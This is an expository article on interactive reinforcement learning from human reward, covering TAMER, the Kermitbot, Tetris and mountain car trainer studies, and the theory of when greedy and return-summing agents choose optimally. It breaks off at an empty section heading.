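# Human trainers' rewards as estimates of long-term value in interactive learning

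## Background: reward, return and value when a person does the judging

Interactive learning from human reward is a way to train a software agent without programming its goal. A human trainer watches the agent act and sends it positive or negative signals, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) recruited ordinary web users to teach a simulated robot, "Kermitbot", to find water as fast as possible. The robot moved one cell every 0.8 seconds on a grid of 30 cells. Trainers pressed the slash key to give reward, which made the screen flash blue, and the "z" key to give punishment, which made it flash red. Several quick presses made a stronger signal.

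If the robot turns a corner towards the water and the trainer presses the slash key, the press could mean several things. She may be rewarding only that step. She may see that the step will get the robot to the water sooner, in which case her reward already includes a forecast. She may also mean that the robot did better than on its last attempt, or simply that the move was correct. Knox and Stone left the strategy to the trainer, who could reward every move she would have made herself or wait until the robot arrived. The software recorded each press as +1 under either strategy.

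If a trainer's reward is already an estimate of an action's long-term value, the agent can take whichever action it predicts the trainer will reward most, without planning further ahead. But if the reward only covers the immediate step, the agent has to work out how to collect the most reward over time, which is a much harder calculation and can lead to quite different behaviour.

### The quantities involved

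The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each time step the agent is in a state s, which is what it can observe of its situation (here, the cell where the robot stands). It takes an action a, such as a move to the left, and arrives in a new state. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The reward, r = R(s, a), is a number that rates the single step just taken. When a person supplies that number, it is called human reward or evaluative feedback, and it can be positive or negative.

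An ordinary learning agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of present and future rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. Kermitbot's shortest route to the water takes 19 moves. A reward of 1 on the last of those moves adds 1 to the return at the start if γ = 1, but only about 0.15 if γ = 0.9. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call an agent with that setting "myopic" in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook.

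The return also measures how good a situation or a choice is. In the formulas below, E stands for the expected (average) result when the agent follows its policy.

- State value, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]: the return the agent can expect from this state onwards.
- Action value, Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]: the return it can expect if it takes this action now and goes back to its policy afterwards.
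- Advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would get from that state on average.

All of these depend on the policy, because what an action leads to depends on what the agent does next. An asterisk (Q*, V*, A*) means that the policy is optimal. The action value can also be written as Q(s, a) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁)], the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. When γ is 0, the second term drops out and the action value equals the expected reward.

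An episodic task stops at a final state and starts again, while a continuing task never stops. Kermitbot's errand can be either, and the trainer sees no difference on the screen. In Knox and Stone's episodic version, the episode ends when the robot reaches the water, and rewards given after it reappears at the start don't count towards the return of earlier steps. In their continuing version, the jump back to the start is treated as another step, so rewards from the next trip do count. A continuing task usually needs γ below 1, since otherwise the return can grow without limit. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

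### Why a programmed reward says so little

A programmer writing a reward for Kermitbot might subtract one point for every step until it reaches the water, a choice Sutton and Barto describe as common for mazes. In this example, the robot is ten steps from the water, and the task is episodic and has no discounting. The table gives the resulting numbers for three possible moves. Its "clumsy learner" is a robot that bumps into the wall half the time in this one cell, takes the correct step the other half, and behaves perfectly everywhere else.

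| Move | Reward | Q* | A* | Advantage for the clumsy learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step nearer the water | −1 | −10 | 0 | +1 |
| Into a wall | −1 | −11 | −1 | −1 |
| One step further away | −1 | −12 | −2 | −2 |

The reward column doesn't help the robot choose a move. Everything it needs for that is in the other columns, which it has to work out for itself.

Programmers deliberately keep the reward this simple so that it specifies what the agent should achieve, not how. Sutton and Barto, for example, would reward a chess-playing agent only for winning and never for taking pieces, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call this signal sparse and delayed but flawless by definition, because the reward and the rules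 of the environment together determine which behaviour is optimal.

A learner has to estimate a state's value. The simplest method is to visit the state many times and average the returns that followed, and most of the field's algorithms are more sophisticated ways of estimating the same number. In the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto say that the central role of value estimation is arguably the most important thing researchers have learned about reinforcement learning in six decades.

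A human trainer can judge an action before its outcome is known. A chess teacher, for example, can object to a blunder on move twelve without waiting for checkmate. Knox and Stone argue that a trainer watching an agent has a model of the long-term effect of its behaviour, so her feedback carries information about whether the behaviour is good or bad in the long run. The feedback is delayed only by the time she takes to judge and respond. She need not be able to do the task herself. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare her to a sports coach who could not match the athlete but still gives useful feedback. Knox and Stone concede that people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

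### Four readings of a key press

An algorithm has to commit itself to some view of what the number means, and researchers have built agents on at least four.

The most direct approach is to treat each key press as a reward to be summed, like a programmed one, and give it to a standard algorithm. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, accept this where the feedback stays the same over time and the trainer means the agent to maximise it. But the trainer must then make sure that her presses leave no loophole for the agent to exploit, which is normally a programmer's job and an odd one to give to someone with only two keys. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes recent systems that still take this approach, training a reward model on live human scores so that the agent can go on learning after the person has left. *Pref-GUIDE* itself proposes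 turning the scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour, because the raw numbers are noisy and inconsistent.

Others interpret the press as an action value. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on robotic manipulation, argues that human feedback, unlike an ordinary reward function, reflects the long-term consequences of each action, so fitting a model to it amounts to learning Q* directly. TAMER, the best-known algorithm of this kind, predicts the human reward for each available action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. To choose a move, the trainer's signals only need to rank the moves in each cell correctly, and nobody expects her to send the table's value of −10 for a correct step.

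Surveys disagree about how to classify TAMER. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, place it under the reward interpretation, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as "reward replacement", while MacGlashan and colleagues note that its predictions can be taken for examples of Q*. At a discount factor of γ = 0, a reward and an action value are the same number, so the two readings differ only in whether the agent adds up the predictions over future steps.

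MacGlashan and colleagues prefer the advantage. On their account, the trainer compares the action with how the agent has been behaving, so her feedback changes as the agent does. In the last column of the table, the correct step is worth +1 while the robot still bumps into the wall half the time. Once the robot always takes that step, the advantage falls to 0 and the trainer can stop giving feedback. A proof in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the fact that advantages average to zero over the agent's own choices in a state. If a trainer gave exact advantages, her praise and blame would therefore cancel out on average, however good or bad the agent was. She would also need to know the agent's policy, which in practice she can only guess at by watching.

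The remaining reading drops magnitudes altogether and takes each press as a label, "right" or "wrong". Zhang and colleagues describe how the algorithm Advise does this while allowing for error. If the trainer labels correctly with probability C, and an action has collected Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is correct is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If a trainer is right 80% of the time, the probability that an action is correct is 0.8 when it has received one more "right" than "wrong" label, and about 0.98 when it has received three more. When an enthusiastic trainer presses the button several times in a row, each press counts here only as another label.

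Under the last three readings, the agent does not need to estimate returns because it relies on the person to forecast them, which the person may or may not be doing.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) already argues for myopic agents. An attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and judge it within moments, so her reward directly labels recent behaviour. The agent should therefore maximise short-term human reward, and summing that reward over the future would be unnecessary computation.

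The idea that trainers' rewards estimate long-term value combines a descriptive claim, that people's signals reflect the long-term consequences they expect, with a practical one, that agents should therefore choose actions by immediate predicted human reward. Knox and Stone's early papers assume the descriptive claim. It is a plausible claim about psychology, but testing it requires studying trainers. Testing the practical claim requires building agents that look ahead by different amounts and seeing which of them learn what the trainer wanted.

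Either claim could hold without the other. A trainer may try to forecast where an action leads and be wrong, and an agent that relies on her immediate reward will then learn the same mistake. Or a myopic agent may do well with a trainer who makes no forecasts and simply rewards every move that follows a route she has in mind, though she presumably gave some thought earlier to where that route leads. The success of myopic agents is therefore only weak evidence about what their trainers were thinking.

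### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

Knox and Stone's 2014 article distinguishes two standards for judging how well an agent does. The learning objective is the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and the task objective is what the trainer wants done. The agent's designer chooses the learning objective, including the discount factor and whether the agent treats the task as episodic or continuing. The agent never sees the task objective, which is in the trainer's head, and it can score perfectly on the learning objective while failing at the task.

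In the episodic version of Kermitbot's errand, a trainer might press the reward key once for every step that brings the robot nearer the water and do nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the direct walk of 19 steps earns a return of about 17, and then the episode ends. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back collects a reward every other move forever, for a return of about 50. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. To make arrival the better choice, the trainer would have to press the key about fifty times when the robot reached the water. A myopic robot receiving the same presses compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 0 at each step, so it walks straight to the water.

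The comparison reverses if the trainer rewards the robot only when it reaches the water. The myopic robot then has nothing to guide it for the first eighteen of the nineteen steps, while an agent with γ = 0.99 can work backwards from the water and find the shortest route.

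## How TAMER chooses actions by predicted human reward

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) takes the action with the highest predicted human reward. It depends on a trainer who judges each step as it happens. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the algorithm on the assumption that the trainer's feedback already takes an action's long-term implications into account.

### The argument and its premises

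When a reward comes late, a learning agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Knox and Stone concluded in 2009 that an attentive trainer removes this problem, leaving only the much smaller one of working out which action from the last second or so the trainer meant.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal later described human reward as "a trivially delayed, full judgment on the desirability of behavior" in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. This description combines several claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

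In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) conjectured, but had not tested, that trainers weigh later consequences, so their feedback follows an action's long-term value more closely than its immediate effect. They don't suppose that trainers compute a discounted sum in their heads. An experimenter could test the conjecture with pairs of situations in which the same move looks equally good at the time but leads to different outcomes. If the conjecture is true, the feedback should differ.

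**The trainer ranks the actions correctly.** Researchers can check this in a task small enough for a computer to find Q*, the optimal action values, by comparing her ranking of the actions in each state with the ranking under Q*.

The trainer's signal comes quickly. The 2009 papers base this on reaction times that William Hockley measured in 1984, when people searched a display and pressed a button. Watching and judging an agent is a similar task, though probably a harder one. Timing trainers' key presses against events in a real training session would give better evidence.

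TAMER assumes that the trainer is responding to something the agent has just done. There was already evidence against this assumption. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal let 18 people train an agent in a virtual kitchen and reward particular objects by clicking on them. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded that object, although the agent had never touched it. Many were apparently rewarding what they expected the agent to do next. Dog owners do the same when they shout "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake, and TAMER would treat the shout as feedback on the staring. For the mountain car study described below, Knox and Stone told trainers not to reward actions they expected but had not yet seen, so the assumption was partly built into the trainers' instructions.

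### Dividing a signal among recent actions

TAMER has three modules. The first assigns each of the trainer's reward signals to recent actions, the second learns to predict these signals, and the third uses the predictions to pick the next action.

In a slow task, it is easy to match the trainer's feedback to the right action. The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, and the trainer judged each placement while the next piece was falling. The agent had already chosen where to place that next piece when her feedback arrived, so it could repeat a bad move once before it learned from the feedback.

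Faster tasks need a model of the delay. Let f(x) be the probability density that a signal comes x seconds after the event it refers to. If a time step began b seconds before the key press and ended e seconds before it, the step's share of the credit is

c = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx,

with e = 0 for a step that is still running. The shares add up to 1, because Knox and Stone treat every signal as aimed at a single action. They concede that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm from it, since the credit spreads over neighbouring steps anyway.

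In the Kermitbot experiments a step lasted 800 milliseconds and the delay was uniform between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, which gives a density of 1/0.25 = 4 per second. If the trainer presses the reward key 0.3 seconds into a step, the event she means happened between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds ago. The part of that window from 0.15 to 0.3 seconds ago belongs to the current step, and the rest belongs to the one before:

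- current step: 4 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.6
- previous step: 4 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.4

So a press worth +1 adds 0.6 to the label of the current action and 0.4 to the label of the previous one. If she had pressed the key 0.1 seconds into the step, all the credit would have gone to the previous action, and from 0.4 seconds onwards it would all have gone to the current one. The agent splits the credit only for presses that fall in between, during a little under a third of each step.

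Mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to climb out of a valley, moves much faster. Its steps last about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so no step can receive more than 37.5% of the credit. A press at the start of a step gives nothing to the step that just ended and splits the credit 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% among the three before that. The trainer can therefore label a stretch of driving in which the car keeps doing the same thing, but not a single push of the accelerator.

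The exact shape of f is a matter of judgement. Knox and Stone first proposed a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that resembles Hockley's reaction times, but in practice they often used a flat curve. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) later explicitly modelled the delay and randomness in human feedback for an agent that combines this feedback with programmed reward.

Even with a good delay model, training can fail if the trainer can't tell what the agent is doing or sensing. Knox, Stone and Breazeal had this problem with Nexi, a wheeled robot that Knox taught five behaviours, such as keeping a conversational distance from an object he moved around. Nexi took a moment to start moving visibly after changing actions, so a reward could go to the wrong action. They made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds so that a trainer could see which action he was rewarding. Sessions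 failed most often because the cameras had lost sight of the object without Knox noticing, and they fixed this by adding an audible alarm.

### Learning to predict the trainer

Each action now has a label, and the second module fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the label from the state and the action. TAMER leaves the choice of method open. The early agents used a linear model, in which a list of numbers f(s, a) describes the action and its setting, and each number has a weight in w:

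Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) f(s, a)

Here h is the trainer's signal and α is a small step size. The second line adjusts the weights to bring the prediction slightly closer to h. When a signal covers several steps, the 2009 version replaces f(s, a) with the credit-weighted average of those steps' descriptions.

Knox and Stone described the Tetris board with 22 numbers, including the height of each column and the count of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). They described a placement by how it changed those numbers. Suppose the trainer's first signal is −1, given for a placement that creates one hole. If α = 0.01 and all weights start at 0, the prediction is 0, the error is −1, and the weight for holes drops by 0.01. From then on, creating a hole anywhere on the board lowers a placement's predicted reward. The agent has to generalise like this because a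 board of 10 by 20 cells has more than 2²⁰⁰ states, and the trainer will comment on a few hundred placements at most.

TAMER has to predict human reward from both the state and the action. When Knox and colleagues tried predicting it from the state alone, the agents learned nothing appreciable. Their explanation is that the trainer would have had to rank all the states correctly, whereas with actions she only has to rank the best one highest in each state.

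This is ordinary supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples, and setting γ = 0 makes it possible. A standard algorithm for learning action values, such as Sarsa, trains Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. That target includes the agent's own current estimate. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent values the next step at 5, the target is 5.5. If the agent later revises the 5 to 2, the target for the same experience falls to 2.8. With γ = 0 the target is 1 both times, because it contains only the trainer's signal. Knox and Stone's published recipe for turning a working Sarsa agent into a TAMER agent begins by setting the discount factor to 0.

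Knox and Stone add in their 2014 article that supervised learning has a practical advantage over value learning because it has more tried methods, such as those for choosing between models. However, the trainer has to tell the agent what to do in each kind of situation and can't just tell it the goal.

The agents also handle a trainer's silence differently. The 2009 algorithm skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, since she may have looked away or be satisfied. In the Kermitbot experiments, the agent updated its model at every step, so silence counted as a reward of 0. If a trainer stops praising an action the agent has mastered, the 2009 agent still predicts a high reward for it, while the Kermitbot agent's prediction gradually falls.

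Recent signals count for more because Knox and colleagues expected trainers to raise their standards. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall first rewards it for approaching the wall, and later only for touching the circle. Suppose an agent learning the same task gets +1 for each of its first ten approaches, then −1 for each of the next five because it didn't touch the circle. The average of those signals is +0.33, so the old praise outweighs the new criticism. If the agent instead starts with an estimate of 0 and moves it a fifth of the way towards each new signal, the estimate ends at about −0.38. The update rule above has this effect without modification.

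Knox and colleagues write that people reward improvement rather than absolute quality, which is in tension with the main argument that human reward estimates long-term value. If so, the same action can earn +1 in one game and nothing in the next, although its long-term consequences are the same, and a single signal is a poor estimate of long-term value. TAMER can still work as long as the trainer prefers the better action in each state and old labels lose their influence fast enough. The only data they had came from Cobot, a software agent in an online chat world, whose users gave it less feedback over time even though it was learning to do what they liked. Either rising standards or boredom would explain the decline.

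### Choosing the next action

The last module computes the predicted human reward, Ĥ(s, a), for every available action and chooses the action with the highest value. Ties are common at the start, when all predictions are 0, and the Tetris agent broke them at random. That agent used the rules of the game to determine the board that would result from each placement, but it did not add any value for later pieces.

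An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest can get stuck, so most learning agents sometimes act at random. Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents rarely needed to. If the trainer dislikes an action, she punishes the agent for it until the action's predicted reward drops below that of another, which the agent then tries. But if she is content with a decent action and unaware of a better one, the agent may never try the better one.

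Later versions changed the parts and kept the scheme. Deep TAMER, for example, uses a deep neural network in place of the linear model.

### Nine people teach Tetris

For the 2008 study, Knox and Stone recruited nine people to train TAMER to play Tetris, and offered a prize to the best trainer. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. In Tetris, pieces fall one at a time, full rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The trainers pressed "p" to reward a placement and "n" to punish it, and could press several times if they felt strongly. After a first practice, they were advised to punish any move that was part of a bad habit and to reward a wanted move heavily when it finally appeared. Knox and Stone used the data from each trainer's third run.

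By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's score without a trainer.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | no improvement yet | 3,183 | 1,500 |
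| Genetic algorithm | no improvement yet | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | no improvement yet | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER's lead at game 3 is large, but smaller than the second row suggests. The developers of the program in that row had an earlier version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but they rejected it because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it had learned. Knox and Stone's own attempts with Sarsa reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

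The other programs then far outperformed TAMER. The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method try many settings of the playing rule and keep the ones that score well, without estimating values. They need thousands of games, but they end up playing far better than any TAMER agent did. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The best single game in the study reached 809 lines.

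Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method, rather than the trainers' limited foresight, caused this ceiling. Some of the high-scoring programs used the same description of the board. A linear model may be able to express an excellent way of playing but still be too crude to fit a person's rewards, and updating with a constant step size had held back other Tetris learners too. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, a 2010 demonstration paper, Knox and Stone mention an improved agent that scored five to ten times higher, or roughly 330 to 660 lines, but they call the figure anecdotal.

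Tetris is a reasonable place to look for far-sighted feedback because a hole does no harm when it appears but later keeps a row from filling. A trainer who punishes the hole straight away gives the agent information about the future, and Knox and colleagues thought the Tetris results seemed to support their conjecture. However, anyone who has played a little Tetris knows that holes are bad, and can press "n" out of habit without forecasting anything.

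The results also don't show whether γ = 0 was the right choice, because no agent in the study received the same kind of human feedback but looked further ahead. The quick learning may have come entirely from the trainers' knowledge of Tetris, and an agent with γ = 0.9 might have learned from them just as quickly, or more slowly.

### Nineteen people teach mountain car

In mountain car, the car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up the hill to the goal, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The programmed reward is −1 per time step, so the car scores better by reaching the goal sooner. A myopic agent can learn to reverse only if the trainer rewards it for reversing, so a trainer who rewarded only movement towards the goal would teach it to fail.

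Knox and Stone had 19 people train three agents each, with twenty trips to the goal per agent, and treated each person's first agent as practice. For comparison, they ran two Sarsa agents that used the same kind of linear model but learned from the programmed reward. Over fifty or more rounds of adjustment, they tuned one to do as well as possible over the first three trips and the other over the first twenty.

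On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the three-trip Sarsa agent throughout. They also beat the twenty-trip Sarsa agent for the first five trips, after which it matched them. Over all twenty trips, the TAMER agents spent less total time getting to the goal than either Sarsa agent. Performance depended a good deal on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-trip agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

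This comparison is fairer than the Tetris one because Knox and Stone ran all the agents themselves on the same task. But the TAMER agent learns from a person and considers only the reward for the current step, while the Sarsa agent learns from a programmed reward and also counts expected future reward. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the human trainer from the effect of the short horizon. Knox and Stone describe their 2014 article as the first comparative analysis of methods that learn only from human reward.

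The trainers' preparation makes it hard to tell whether they were forecasting. Knox and Stone instructed the AI students and postdocs to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the goal and when to change direction. When they pressed "p" as the agent reversed up the far slope, they may have been thinking ahead to the momentum it would gain, or they may have recognised the move from their own driving a few minutes earlier.

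## Theory: when choosing the best-rated action is optimal

A greedy agent uses only the order of a trainer's ratings, not their size. Let H(s, a) be the rating that a trainer gives action a in state s, and suppose the agent has learned to predict it without error. Taking the action with the highest H is optimal if, in every state, the highest-rated action is one with the highest Q*. If several actions share the top rating, each must have the highest Q*, because the agent may take any of them.

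The condition is enough because Q*(s, a) already assumes optimal behaviour after the first step. The agent loses no return by taking an action with the highest Q* if it acts optimally afterwards, and it does, because it picks another such action in each later state. If the top-rated action in some state has a lower Q* than the best action there, an agent starting in that state falls short of the best possible return by at least the difference.

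### A corridor with the goal three steps away

An agent stands in a long corridor, three steps from the goal, and can step forward or back. Each step gives a reward of −1, γ = 1, and the episode ends at the goal. Stepping forward leaves two more steps, so Q* is −3. Stepping back uses one step and leaves four to go, so Q* is −5. Subtracting the best return, −3, from each value gives an A* of 0 for forward and −2 for back.

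The last column of the table shows each signal's total over a loop in which the agent steps forward and then back.

| Signal | Forward | Back | Sum over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Q* | −3 | −5 | −7 |
| A* | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| "Right" or "wrong" label | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| A trainer's ratings | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

(The loop's step back starts two steps from the goal, where its Q* is −4, so the Q* sum is −7. The other signals are the same in every cell.)

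The task reward can't guide a myopic agent, since both actions cost 1. Looking three steps ahead doesn't help either, because every three-step plan costs 3. The agent has to look four steps ahead to find that walking straight is best, since that walk ends after three steps while the other plans cost 4. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call the number of steps an agent has to consider to identify the best action from the rewards the "reward horizon". Their learning algorithm needs an amount of experience that grows exponentially with this horizon but doesn't depend on the number of states in the task. In the corridor, every signal except the task reward has a horizon of one, so the agent can choose the best action from feedback on a single step.

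Q* meets the optimality condition trivially. A* also meets it because it is Q* minus V*(s), which does not depend on the action. Labels meet it if the trainer consistently marks the optimal actions "right" and all others "wrong".

More generally, a trainer can add the same amount to all her ratings in a state, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without changing which action a greedy agent chooses. For example, multiplying the ratings of +1 and −0.5 by 4/3 and subtracting 4⅓ gives the Q* values of −3 and −5. The trainer can therefore rate actions more generously near the goal than far from it, and she doesn't need to know how many steps remain.

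When γ = 1, an agent that always chooses an action with the highest Q* may never reach the goal. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Stepping back then has the same Q* as stepping forward, because the agent can always return, so an agent that breaks ties badly may wander forever. A negative reward for each step or a discount factor below 1 prevents this.

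### Ratings that assume imperfect behaviour

To rate an action by its Q*, a trainer has to know what optimal behaviour would achieve afterwards. She may find it easier to imagine taking over the controls herself, in which case her rating is the action's value under her own policy. Suppose that in the cell three steps from the goal she steps back two times in three, and that from every other cell she walks straight towards the goal. Starting from that cell, she needs seven steps on average to reach the goal. She rates forward at −3 and back at −9, since stepping back and returning takes two steps and leaves her with the same seven to go. The agent chooses forward and arrives in three steps, so it does better than its trainer's average of seven.

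An agent that always takes the action with the highest such rating has an expected return at least as high as the trainer's. Her expected return is an average of the ratings of the actions she might take, and the highest rating can't be below that average. The agent therefore does at least as well as she would if it takes the top-rated action once and then lets her choose every later action. The same argument applies to each further step the agent controls. This result is the policy improvement theorem.

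The result may still fall short of optimal. For example, the cell could have a side door to a passage that reaches the goal in four more steps, with a hatch in the passage's first cell that reaches it in one. The trainer no longer steps back in the corridor, but she always walks past the hatch. She therefore rates the door at −5 and forward at −3, so the agent walks forward and reaches the goal in three steps, although going through the door and the hatch would take two. If the agent had started in the passage, it would have used the hatch, which she rates at −1 against −4 for walking on, but it never enters the passage from the cell.

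A trainer who judges by the agent's current policy can get it to take the door, but she has to give feedback more than once. If the agent also walks past the hatch at first, her first round of ratings is the same as before. Choosing the best-rated actions then gives the agent a new policy, which would use the hatch. In the second round she therefore rates the door at −2, and the agent takes it. A trainer who keeps judging by her own habits would rate the door at −5 every time. MacGlashan and colleagues note that choosing the action with the highest advantage always improves a policy that isn't yet optimal. A finite task has a finite number of fixed policies, so enough rounds lead to an optimal one.

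But to rate the door at −2, the trainer must know that the learner would now use the hatch, and the learner hasn't yet had a chance to show this.

A learner also can't safely compare ratings from different rounds. If the hatch is boarded up, the passage takes five steps in all, and a learner with the trainer's old habit averages seven. Relative to that average, the door has an advantage of +2 and forward has +4. Once the learner always goes forward, the advantages fall to −2 and 0. If it has updated its rating for forward to 0 but still remembers +2 for the door, it chooses the door. COACH, the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues built for this kind of feedback, avoids the problem by using each signal to adjust the policy directly, without storing a rating.

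### What happens when the agent adds ratings up

If a trainer gives +1 for each step toward the goal and −0.5 for each step away, a greedy agent walks straight to the goal and collects 3 in total. An agent that maximises the sum of the same ratings at γ = 1 can collect more by stepping forward and back, as Kermitbot could, because each loop adds 0.5. It can always add another loop before it reaches the goal, so it gains by delaying arrival indefinitely.

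The argument holds for any positive circuit, meaning a loop whose ratings sum to some S > 0. At γ = 1, an agent that completes k laps earns kS, which grows without limit as k increases, while an agent that ends at the goal earns a finite amount. Knox and Stone point out that no reward for reaching the goal, however large, can change this.

A discount factor below 1 makes the value of the loop finite. Let c = S/n be the average rating per step. The value of each state on the loop is the rating of its step plus γ times the value of the next state. Averaging this over the whole loop gives

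v = c + γv, so v = c/(1 − γ),

where v is the average value of the states on the loop. At least one of them must be worth that much or more. For ratings that average 0.5 a step and γ = 0.99, this gives 0.5/0.01 = 50, the figure for Kermitbot's pacing.

The corridor loop gives an average reward of 0.25 per step, so its discounted return at γ = 0.99 is about 25, compared with 2.97 for walking to the goal. The agent's best plan is to walk to the last cell before the goal and keep turning back there.

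The problem appears even at a lower discount factor than that. In the last cell, arriving earns 1 immediately, while turning back first earns −0.5 + γ + γ², which is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.82. Knox and Stone observe that researchers using programmed rewards rarely set γ below 0.9. An agent with an ordinary discount factor would therefore fail in this corridor, even though all the trainer's ratings favor the right direction.

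The trainer could prevent this by making sure that the rewards around every loop add up to zero or less. In the corridor, she would have to punish each step back at least as strongly as she praises a step forward. An open room has far more loops to check. Knox and Stone suspect that people would find it very unnatural to give feedback this way, and most of the trainers they studied gave more praise than punishment.

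The difficulty comes from the zero point of the scale. With the trainer's ratings of +1 and −0.5, the loop sums to +0.5, so an agent that maximizes the sum of its ratings gains by repeating it. Subtracting 0.25 from both ratings gives +0.75 and −0.75, and the loop then sums to zero. A greedy agent acts the same way in both cases because the shift doesn't change which action is rated highest.

Even exact Q* values can create a positive circuit. If reaching the goal also gives a reward of 10, the optimal behaviour and A* stay the same, but Q* rises by 10 everywhere. The Q* values around the loop then sum to 7 + 6 = 13. An agent that adds up Q* gains by staying in the loop because it counts the same future reward again at every step.

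One remedy is to treat the task as continuing. Walking forward then earns 1 per step indefinitely, while the loop still averages 0.25, so the trainer's original ratings also work for a far-sighted agent.

### Ratings with a maximum of zero

For some ratings, the same policies are optimal whether an agent tries to choose the best-rated action at each step or to maximise the sum of ratings over time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if the highest reward in every state is 0, a policy maximises return if and only if it always takes an action with the highest immediate reward, whatever the discount factor.

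The proof is short. No reward is above 0, so no return can be above 0. Every state offers at least one action with a reward of 0, and an agent that always takes such an action gets a return of exactly 0. The best possible value of every state is therefore 0. Putting this into the formula for the action value gives

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · 0 = r(s, a).

Each action is worth exactly its immediate reward, so looking further ahead can't change the ranking, and γ drops out. (Here Q* is the best return measured in these rewards, whatever the original task was.)

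The optimal advantage, A*, always meets this condition, since the best action in any state has an advantage of 0. In the corridor, an agent that adds up A* gets 0 for walking straight to the goal and loses 2 on every loop. The trainer's rewards of +1 and −0.5 don't meet the condition, but subtracting 1 from each gives 0 and −1.5, which do. This doesn't change a greedy agent's choices, but an agent that sums rewards now walks to the goal.

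Knox and colleagues made this correction in 90 small grid worlds, using estimates of A* learned from simulated preferences. They subtracted the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates for that state. Agents that planned ahead then performed the same as greedy ones.

They still advise against using the correction in practice, because it is only right if the ratings already account for the future. It changes both of the corridor's task rewards from −1 to 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal. Someone who isn't sure whether the numbers are rewards or advantages can't tell whether the correction will fix them or remove the agent's incentive to do the task.

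Without the correction, the behavior of a summing agent with no discounting depends on the loop with the highest sum. If that sum is positive, the agent never finishes. If it is negative, the agent always finishes, even in a task it should continue indefinitely. Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs. Summing and greedy agents performed differently in 75 of them, and in 73 of those the better agent was the predicted one. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

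### The link to reward shaping

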